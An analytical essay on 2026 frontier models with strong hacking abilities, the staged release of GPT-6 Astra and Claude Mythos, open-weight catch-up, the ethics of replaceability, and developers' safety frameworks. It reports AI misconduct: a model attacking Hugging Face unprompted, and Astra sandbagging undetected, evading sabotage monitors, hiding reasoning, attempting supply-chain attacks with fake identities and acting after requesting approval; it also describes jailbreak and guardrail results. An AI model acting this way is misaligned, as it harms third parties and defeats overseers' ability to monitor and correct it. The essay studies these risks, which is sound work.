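On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above "High" on the company's scale of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and was monitoring the model for risky actions during training, testing and use. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says this may have been the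 first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its models over hacking risks.

The company also paused some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI used it to secure its training computers. It was not a decision to stop building Astra. The largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

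On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026), and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks after the first warning.

### How capable Astra is

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer. They set a goal, then only supervised and gave no hints. Within 29 hours, Astra, with up to 64 helper agents, had built a working attack on the browser from previously unknown flaws. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release, and Astra produced one in another 12 hours. On the kernel, it went from an ordinary user's privileges to higher ones within 12 hours.

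The scores on standard tests are harder to interpret. Astra got 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 78.5 percent, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI suspects that Astra's score is inflated because its training data included information about old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws made public after Astra's training cutoff. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it discovered and used two zero-days during the test.

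Irregular, a security company, also tested Astra before release. It set the model goals on real, current software and hardware, without planting any flaws. Astra met 86 of 226 goals and Sol met 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the success rates by difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

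Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's Critical rating, whose definition refers to attacks on hardened systems. Test conditions may explain some of the difference, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and a large team of helper agents, while Irregular tested it without the public internet. Teams may also differ on whether a given browser counts as hardened. OpenAI's rating follows the more alarming result, which is sensible when two results disagree about danger.

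### What OpenAI limited

OpenAI left some of Astra's hacking ability open to the public but restricted certain functions, mainly writing exploits and simulating attacks, to users who pass a check. The scheme, called Daybreak, is open to organisations and to individuals who verify their identity, although OpenAI began with a small group of testers.

Astra is the same model at both access levels, but how much security work it completes depends on what OpenAI has verified about the user. It completed 2.4 percent of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit with standard access, and 92 percent with an access level called Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks that test a client's defences, the figure rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws, but only 3.5 percent of a set of more open-ended hacking requests.

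Defenders without that status lose a lot. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. A small firm that wants to know whether a flaw in its own website is exploitable must apply for access, use an older tool or hire someone to check.

For everyone else, OpenAI used several layers of guardrails. Astra's training makes it refuse 91.5 percent of a set of hacking requests written as jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for Sol. A fast classifier also picks out messages on risky topics, and a slower one checks them and blocks dangerous answers. Accounts that look risky get a stricter version. A request that gets past the trained refusal still has to get past the classifiers, so 8.5 percent is not the miss rate of the whole system. How much the extra layers help depends on whether they fail on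 the same requests. In biology, OpenAI trains the refusals and the classifiers separately to make shared failures less likely.

Four outside firms tried to break these safeguards with more information than an ordinary user would have, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. But OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got help with writing exploits, and the company added defences against them.

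The best outside figures on both kinds of error come from biology. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, sent the guarded model dangerous requests that it thought the model should refuse, along with harmless ones. Astra failed to refuse 17.1 percent of the dangerous requests and failed to answer 4.7 percent of the harmless ones, compared with about 34 percent and 1 percent for Sol. Between Sol and Astra, OpenAI had roughly halved the failures on dangerous requests and accepted several times as many on harmless ones.

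### When nobody asks for an attack

Vetting and filtering are meant to protect against dangerous users. The Hugging Face incident showed that a model can also attack a real company without being asked, and checking the user's honesty doesn't prevent that. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reads Astra's written reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task.

The monitor may be less reliable than it sounds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put anything incriminating there. When testers told Astra to hide what it was doing, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. These results show what Astra can do under instruction rather than what it tends to do. In a test based on the Hugging Face incident,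 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

Some findings from independent testers were less reassuring. In simulations, Astra tried to attack open-source projects to reach the people who use their code, and created fake identities. It sometimes asked for permission and then went ahead without a human's approval. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that OpenAI's launch announcement left these findings out. Socket sells security software, so it gains from alarm about such attacks, but the findings it cites come from OpenAI's own system card.

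### What each company would not ship

| Decision | What the public got | What vetted users got | What the company treated as unshippable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Nothing | The model, for cybersecurity work | The model |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | The model, with risky requests sent to a weaker one | The model with fewer safeguards | The version with fewer safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | The model, with most exploit writing blocked | Exploit writing and simulated attacks | Certain functions |

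The companies held back less each time, even though the models were getting better at attacking software. Better guardrails explain part of this. Anthropic said in April that it was waiting for safeguards, and Astra's refusals rose from 59 to 91.5 percent. But most of the evidence that the guardrails are good enough comes from the companies themselves, which also had strong reasons to sell. Bove notes that Anthropic was racing OpenAI to list its shares when the government shut off its models. Axios observed in August that both companies had slowed or staggered releases, but neither had stopped releasing models.

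The June and September decisions are more alike than they look in the table. In both, the public uses a model that could write serious exploits, and filters and training limit access to that ability. Someone who found a broad enough jailbreak could get much of what vetted users have. In April, an outsider could not use Mythos Preview without stealing the model or a partner's account. In October, Anthropic went further in varying access by user. It opened a programme with three levels of access to its strongest models and moved the Glasswing partners into one of the levels. Security professionals can apply to the programme.

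There is little evidence yet on how much misuse the guardrails have let through. Axios reported that before Mythos Preview, China had used Anthropic's models to automate a spying campaign against 30 organisations, and criminals had used models to write scripts and negotiate ransoms. Anthropic's posts on Fable 5 and OpenAI's system card for Astra describe no real attack by an outsider using either model. On 30 June Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor and said that nobody had found a universal one, meaning one that unlocks a range of dangerous abilities.

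This is mildly encouraging, but both companies were writing within weeks of release, and they can count only the misuse their monitoring detects. Victims may not recognize the misuse either, because an exploit written by a model can look just like one written by a person.

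## Whether withholding helps when others will ship

When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the head of its testing team expected other companies to match the model in six to 18 months, but it took less than five. At the end of August the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which is nearly as good at attacking software, for anyone to download. The obvious reaction is the title of a piece in the security newsletter Risky Business, *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

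The argument behind that reaction applies to any dangerous capability:

1. A rival or an open-weight developer will soon offer the same thing.
2. Withholding it therefore prevents little harm.
3. Withholding also costs users, defenders and the more careful developer something.

So the developer should ship, with guardrails. Some companies have written a version of this into their own safety rules.

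### How far behind the others are

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's test score and finding when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this for hacking in October 2026 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). It used a single index built from about fifteen hacking benchmarks, which mostly test how well a model constructs exploits. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). Those closed models came out six to seven months before the October comparison. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

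Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured general ability instead, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the open model to when the open model's weights became public. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Epoch's figure also grows this way, so the gap in hacking was probably nearer five months when GLM-5.3 came out.

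The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the lag between models by comparing their release dates, so its figures don't grow with time.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model at about that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
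| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months, in October |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days, on 3 December |
| Raschka, general ability | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days, on 3 December |

In 2025 AISI measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking, so the gap seems to have narrowed. The measured lag also depends on the test. An older analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the figure from private tests is probably more accurate.

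The prediction that others will soon catch up has held up well for hacking, but it is less certain for other capabilities. AISI says its results don't support conclusions about anything besides hacking, and a general index provides little evidence about, for example, a biology model whose developer left data on viruses out of the training data.

A closed rival with decent guardrails is a much weaker reason to ship than an open-weight one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview within the same month, but OpenAI can still filter requests and ban users, which Z.ai can't do with downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but failed against guarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes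 with Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch also used GLM-5.3 to attack browsers and got no refusals.

The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose three companies would each hold back a model if the other two did. If each assumes the others won't, all three will ship. Z.ai's conduct suggests that rivals do respond to one another. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test its safety controls and gave selected security partners early access. The delay was short, but Z.ai was under no obvious commercial pressure to wait at all, and its scheme looks a lot like a short version of Anthropic's.

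Announcing a withheld model can also speed up rivals. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier on Security), the security expert Bruce Schneier writes that after Mythos Preview showed such attacks were possible, open-source programmers scrambled to get similar results from other models by improving the harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools and directs its work. A company in Prague used a much smaller model to reproduce the few abilities that outsiders could verify.

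### What marginal risk measures

If others will soon have a model, whether withholding it still prevents much harm depends on its marginal risk, which is the expected harm if the developer releases it minus the expected harm if the developer doesn't. "On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out how to estimate marginal risk for open-weight models, comparing them with closed models and with older tools such as web search.

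Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst first specifies the threat, meaning who would do what to whom, then identifies the risk that already exists without the model and the existing defences against it. The fourth step is to look for evidence of the risk the model adds. The analyst then asks how easily defenders could deal with that added risk, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties. Using this method in early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues thought that open models added little risk through automated searches for software flaws, but a considerable amount through fake nude images. The finding on software flaws is now badly out of date because of when it was made, not because of a flaw in the method.

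Anthropic used the same kind of reasoning in June, when it pointed out that weaker models could produce what the Amazon researchers had got from Fable 5. But that comparison was with tools people already had, while the argument against withholding depends on tools people will have later. In April no criminal could download anything like Mythos Preview, so the marginal risk of releasing it without guardrails was large. That risk would have shrunk over the following months as other models caught up, but an attack in May would still do damage, even if the attacker could have done the same thing in September.

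An example with invented numbers shows what a delay can be worth. Suppose a capability leads to 40 serious attacks a month once attackers have it, and that defenders who also have it need six months to fix enough flaws to halve that number. A rival will release the same capability in six months whatever the developer does. After 18 months:

- If the developer ships to everyone now, there are 40 attacks a month for six months and 20 a month for the next twelve, or 480.
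- If the developer gives it to nobody, the first six months are quiet, and then the same sequence begins. The total is 360.
- If the developer gives it only to defenders, the first six months are quiet and the next twelve have 20 attacks each, or 240.

Withholding the model from everyone mostly postpones the harm, while releasing it to defenders first avoids the worst period, but only if they make the necessary fixes. Schneier makes the same point about society in general. He argues that a ban brings a short delay, which might be useful if people used it to coordinate, but he doubts they will.

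Marginal risk can also understate the total increase in risk when many developers use it one after another. Five releases that each raise the existing risk by 10 percent raise it by 61 percent in total, though every developer can truthfully say that its own model changed little. A regulator should therefore also compare the risk after the latest release with the risk at a fixed date in the past.

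### What defenders did with five months

Project Glasswing was close to a real trial of the defenders-first approach. Anthropic reported on 22 May that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks. How many they fixed matters more, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Companies that maintain their own software seem to have used the time well. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a previous version. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities that notable organisations disclosed in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. Vendors usually disclose a flaw when they have a fix for it, so presumably many of these were fixed. The count doesn't show which of them AI found.

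Open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, did far worse. Anthropic's public tally for 22 May listed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects, and 97 of the flaws had a patch (quoted in Openwall, 2026). The harshest later assessment is Patrick Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026). On 2 November Anthropic's ledger listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed, up from 202 on 8 September, shortly after GLM-5.3 became available.

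Those figures make the project look worse than it was. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked them against Anthropic's dashboard, which also counted 629 flaws that maintainers had patched, whether or not they had replied to the report. Anthropic had by then reported only 5,087 of its findings to maintainers, so they had fixed about one in eight of the flaws they knew about. Neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft or Cisco repaired in their own products. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Still, fixing one in eight flaws in seven months did not give the projects concerned much of a head start.

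The delay came partly from human checking, and in October Anthropic began sending unchecked reports to projects that asked for them. Some of those reports wasted people's time. VulnCheck counted 34 published reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and the maintainers had rejected 19 of them as not vulnerabilities. Earlier, curl's lead developer had spent hours on five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos and found one minor flaw among them.

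Even a quick security fix can leave users at risk, because AI can turn it into an attack before they receive it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model worked out what each fix was for and built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 in computing each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Preparing the experiments had cost over $100,000, and similar attacks on Chrome failed after about as much spending. To attack the most recent versions of Firefox, the model also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since repaired.

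Mozilla was among the partners that used their head start best, but it was still exposed once attackers could get a capable model. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to deploy them, and deliver updates faster. If companies did that, the same five-month delay would give more protection. On the present evidence, the delay prevented a fair amount of harm in software from well-staffed companies and rather little in other software, but nobody has good figures for how many attacks it averted. Garrity notes that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws he credits to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but it could equally mean that the fixes arrived in time.

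### Who gets access, and who decides

Withholding a model from the public while supplying it to selected defenders has its own drawback, because somebody has to select them. The first Glasswing partners included several of the richest companies in the world. In June the US government decided which organisations could have Mythos 5 back, and users elsewhere had no say. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai promoted GLM-5.3 as a challenge to restricted access, and argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not controlled by a few closed-model companies.

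This objection is serious for reasons beyond fairness. A company on the list can secure its products months before a competitor can. A government on the list can use the model to break into other countries' systems as well as to protect its own, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which it was doing. AISI, which is not opposed to safeguards, also lists advantages of open weights: users can run the model privately, adapt it, and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. Open weights can also cost less to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $46 with GLM-5.2.

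Most people benefit from a patch without using the model that found the flaw, which partly answers the objection. A dentist's office gets a safer browser even if it isn't on the list of those with access to the model. This doesn't help a small firm that writes its own software, so it matters how broad the list is. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic's October programme widened it. But a company still decides who qualifies, and an independent body with published criteria and an appeals process would answer more of the objection.

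The objection is also hard to reconcile with the claim that rivals will soon catch up. If they do so in five months, the organisations with early access keep their advantage for only five months, and it is hard to argue that this is too short to protect anybody but long enough to entrench a monopoly. The best reply is that the same organisations get the same head start with every new model, so they may always be about half a year ahead of everyone else. That seems right to me only if the list of organisations with early access stays closed. Expanding it quickly after each launch would largely avoid the problem.

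### The suspicion of marketing

Many people suspect that when companies call a model "too dangerous to release", they are really advertising how good it is. Schneier called the Mythos announcement "obviously self-serving" and, in his blog post *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". OpenAI faced the same suspicion in 2019, when it held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 over fears of misuse. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

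The danger from Mythos Preview seems to have been real, though Anthropic also seems to have welcomed the publicity. A company's motive doesn't settle whether its model is dangerous, so the useful evidence comes from people who don't profit from the announcement. Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its hacking index. AISI counted it and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing. Schneier objects that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. He may be right, since Epoch's index mostly measures exploiting them, but exploitation was the ability that worried Anthropic most.

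However, withholding can't be both very good publicity and very costly for the careful developer, though some critics make both complaints. A fairer view is that it costs a company sales and improves its reputation, in proportions that outsiders can't see. Users and legitimate defenders lose something when a model is withheld, but they also lose something when it ships with guardrails, since the filters on Fable 5 and Astra turn away people who are repairing software. The argument's conclusion therefore doesn't follow even where its premises hold. A developer could give defenders the full model first and release a guarded version later, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

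### When somebody else would do it anyway

Hardly anyone would accept a small marginal risk as a justification for opening a new undressing site, even though nearly all of its customers would probably otherwise use one of the 181 sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted in March.

The consequences alone don't seem to explain that. A new site might lower prices, advertise to people who had never considered such a thing, and make the business look normal. These effects are real but might be tiny, and the site would seem just as wrong without them. Similarly, a thief who takes an unlocked bicycle wrongs its owner even if another thief would have taken it ten minutes later.

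Philosophers have discussed this as a problem of replaceability and complicity. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to a more zealous chemist. If only consequences count, George should take the job, since his family needs the money and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams thought this reasoning left out something important, that George would be the one doing the work.

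Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to counting consequences. In "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975), he accepted that the excuse sometimes has force, but argued that people use it too freely, ignoring small effects that add up and forgetting that a refusal can influence what others do. William MacAskill went further in a 2014 paper on careers, arguing that because someone else would fill the post, a person may often take a well-paid job in a morally controversial industry to give the money away.

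Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for what the group does together, however little difference their own part made. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden, in which no single bomber crew made much difference to the destruction.

The two kinds of AI product differ in what their makers intend. The operator of an undressing site wants its customers to make the pictures. Its reason to stop is that it is taking part in the harm, and that holds no matter how far open-weight models lag behind. Anthropic and OpenAI don't want anyone to rob a bank with their models, and they lose nothing when a filter prevents it. They still bear some responsibility for harm they can foresee, but the case for withholding rests mainly on how much harm a release would add, so it weakens as open-weight models catch up.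 A developer could reasonably relax its guardrails on tasks GLM-5.3 can already do and keep them on tasks only its own model can do.

Reasons against taking part can turn into concern for keeping one's own hands clean. If George could have prevented a massacre by taking the job, his refusal would look self-indulgent. An operator might likewise propose a milder undressing app, with consent checks, to draw customers away from worse ones. This could in principle be a good reason, but the operator would need evidence that customers would switch to a site that refused most of their requests.

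## The limits AI developers have set themselves

Several leading developers have written frontier safety frameworks, which set out in advance what would make them hold a model back. In most of them, the company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for it. The company tests each new model and promises to have certain safeguards in place before releasing any model that crosses the threshold.

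Nearly all the frameworks provide for only one kind of refusal, "not yet", which means that the company will release the model once the safeguards are good enough. They do not provide for "do not ship", which means that no safeguard would be good enough.

### What OpenAI tracks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only what the company calls severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk passes five tests:

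- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the AI capability to the harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can test for abilities that closely track the danger.
- Severe: the harm could reach the scale just described.
- Net new: people could not do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it from following.

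Three categories pass, and each has two thresholds.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |
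| AI self-improvement | Is worth a good mid-career research engineer to every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing it. At the Critical level, it also needs safeguards during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified them.

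OpenAI's biology tests for GPT-6 Astra show what crossing a threshold involves. OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, on which human virologists had averaged 22 percent. It set the cutoff at 31 percent, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra got 56 percent. On a second test, about laboratory know-how that rarely gets written down, the cutoff was 80 percent and Astra got 63. But Astra had declined to fully answer about a quarter of the questions. When OpenAI counted those as correct to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90. Astra stayed below the cutoff on a third test, about repairing faulty lab protocols. OpenAI treated Astra as High because it passed three of the four tests for High and none of the four for Critical.

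The company calls that rating precautionary because studies in real laboratories might still lower it. The tests also assume that the model performs as well as it can, and a threshold is of little use if a model can deliberately score just below it. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the spoiled answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of them from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to do this covertly.

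### Who decides, and what they can decide

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest better ones or a more limited release. The framework doesn't list abandoning the model as an option. The group is supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and OpenAI's leaders can reject them, with a board committee overseeing the decision. The framework doesn't fix how much remaining risk is acceptable, so the group and the leaders decide in each case what "sufficiently" means.

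It can be reasonable for a developer to withhold a model only until safeguards improve. A model that finds software flaws, for example, is useful to the people who repair them, and it would be odd to promise never to release one, whatever safeguards are invented later. But the commitment is only as firm as its condition, which the company can loosen.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in an area if a rival releases a system with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

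The last condition should prevent a downward spiral between companies that both keep to the clause. If one company lowers its safeguards to just above the other's, the other can't respond by going lower still, because its safeguards would have to stay above the first's. The condition restricts a company very little when a rival has released an open-weight model whose filters anyone can remove, since almost any safeguard is more protective than that. The only remaining check is then OpenAI's own judgement that the overall risk would not rise much, and many small increases can add up.

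Even in ordinary decisions, where the clause does not apply, the advisory group must consider the existing risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

### The first model at Critical

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It had not done so when it warned that Astra might be Critical for hacking. Soon after that warning, in August 2026, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. In September it released Astra under the existing framework, using the 2025 definition of Critical almost word for word. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify" its new practices.

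Whether OpenAI kept its own rule depends on how one reads "until we have specified safeguards". On a generous reading, OpenAI specified them in August, so the duty to halt ended almost as soon as it began. On a stricter reading, OpenAI had to settle the Critical standard before seeing whether a model could meet it. Instead, it worked out the standard while preparing that model for release, when it had an incentive to choose a standard the model could pass.

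The safeguards were substantial. Software checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If they find a likely breach of an important security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored.

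However, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this monitoring was not running on the model that had broken into Hugging Face in July. According to the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what that model could do. Frameworks in general have this weakness because they give the strongest protections to models the company already believes are dangerous, so an error in testing carries over into every later step.

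A framework also needs people to apply it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which the company disputes. Axios noted that several senior safety staff had recently left, including the head of safety systems.

OpenAI's newer proposal, in the September post, is that developers make the argument earlier, by having structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries, although OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" for now. Actually requiring a safety case would put the burden on whoever wants to go ahead, which the advisory group's present options do only in part.

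### The pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards that a model would need once it became capable enough. Anthropic also committed to stop training more powerful models if its models' abilities outgrew its capacity to meet the safeguards, and to resume only once it had caught up.

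That was still a "not yet", but a demanding one, because it covered training as well as release. From October 2024, however, a footnote in the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This rule would therefore let a company in second place continue developing a model it thought quite likely to cause a catastrophe.

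Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be vague in practice. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, although passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish.

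The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that governments and other companies would act in response to a crossed threshold, but it found that governments were more interested in competitiveness and growth.

The third was that the higher levels might require things no company could do alone. A RAND report had described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model. It judged the standard "currently not possible" and said meeting it would probably take help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined its upper levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the point of the policy.

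The third reason is the most persuasive but also the most awkward, because a promise to pause matters only when a company can't build the required safeguards in time, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when that began to look likely. In Anthropic's defence, a pause by one careful company might have achieved little if less careful ones kept going, which is the replaceability argument again. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping the company's model training wouldn't have helped anyone.

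GovAI accepted the new policy with reservations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was more critical. He credited Anthropic with announcing the change openly before it was put to the test, but said the company had broken promises other people relied on. He thinks this makes future agreements harder, both with Anthropic and between companies and governments. He seems right about that. Anthropic explains the change by saying that the largest risks need collective action, which depends on companies believing one another's commitments.

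In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes two lists of measures, those it plans to take whatever other developers do and those it thinks the whole industry should take. It sets public goals for its safety work and grades its own progress, but doesn't treat the goals as hard commitments. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which explains what its models can do, what could go wrong and how the safeguards are supposed to prevent it. In some circumstances outside experts must review a version of the report with little or nothing redacted.

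Disclosure has thus largely replaced stopping in the policy. Anthropic says that the need to comply with the older version pushed it to build the classifiers against chemical and biological weapons that it switched on in May 2025, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one. It is less clear that a list of goals will influence engineers as much when they are trying to meet a launch date.

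Two later decisions suggest that little now depends on the written rules. In April, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, though it said its policy did not require this. In August, while OpenAI was pausing some of its training, Anthropic said that no pause on its most capable models was needed as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios.

### What an outside reviewer found

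METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of part of an Anthropic Risk Report on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

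Any framework built on "not yet" relies on safeguards to take over as capability grows. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, each more capable model removes some of that protection. The safeguards then have to replace it, and METR did not think they had been shown to be able to do so.

METR also wrote that the report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If METR's doubt is justified, Anthropic might have reached the same verdict of "low" even if the risk had been considerably greater, so the verdict alone is weak evidence. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was worse than the public evidence implied.

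The review is limited to what models might do on their own initiative, so it contains little about how well Claude's filters stop a user who wants a weapon. Anthropic deserves credit for letting an outsider see enough to write it.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" in areas such as biological weapons, hacking and AI research. When a model reaches one, the company writes a safety case and releases the model only after its governance bodies find that the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. This condition can delay a release but does not permanently forbid it. According to the framework, some measures benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them, which is a weaker version of OpenAI's clause about rivals.

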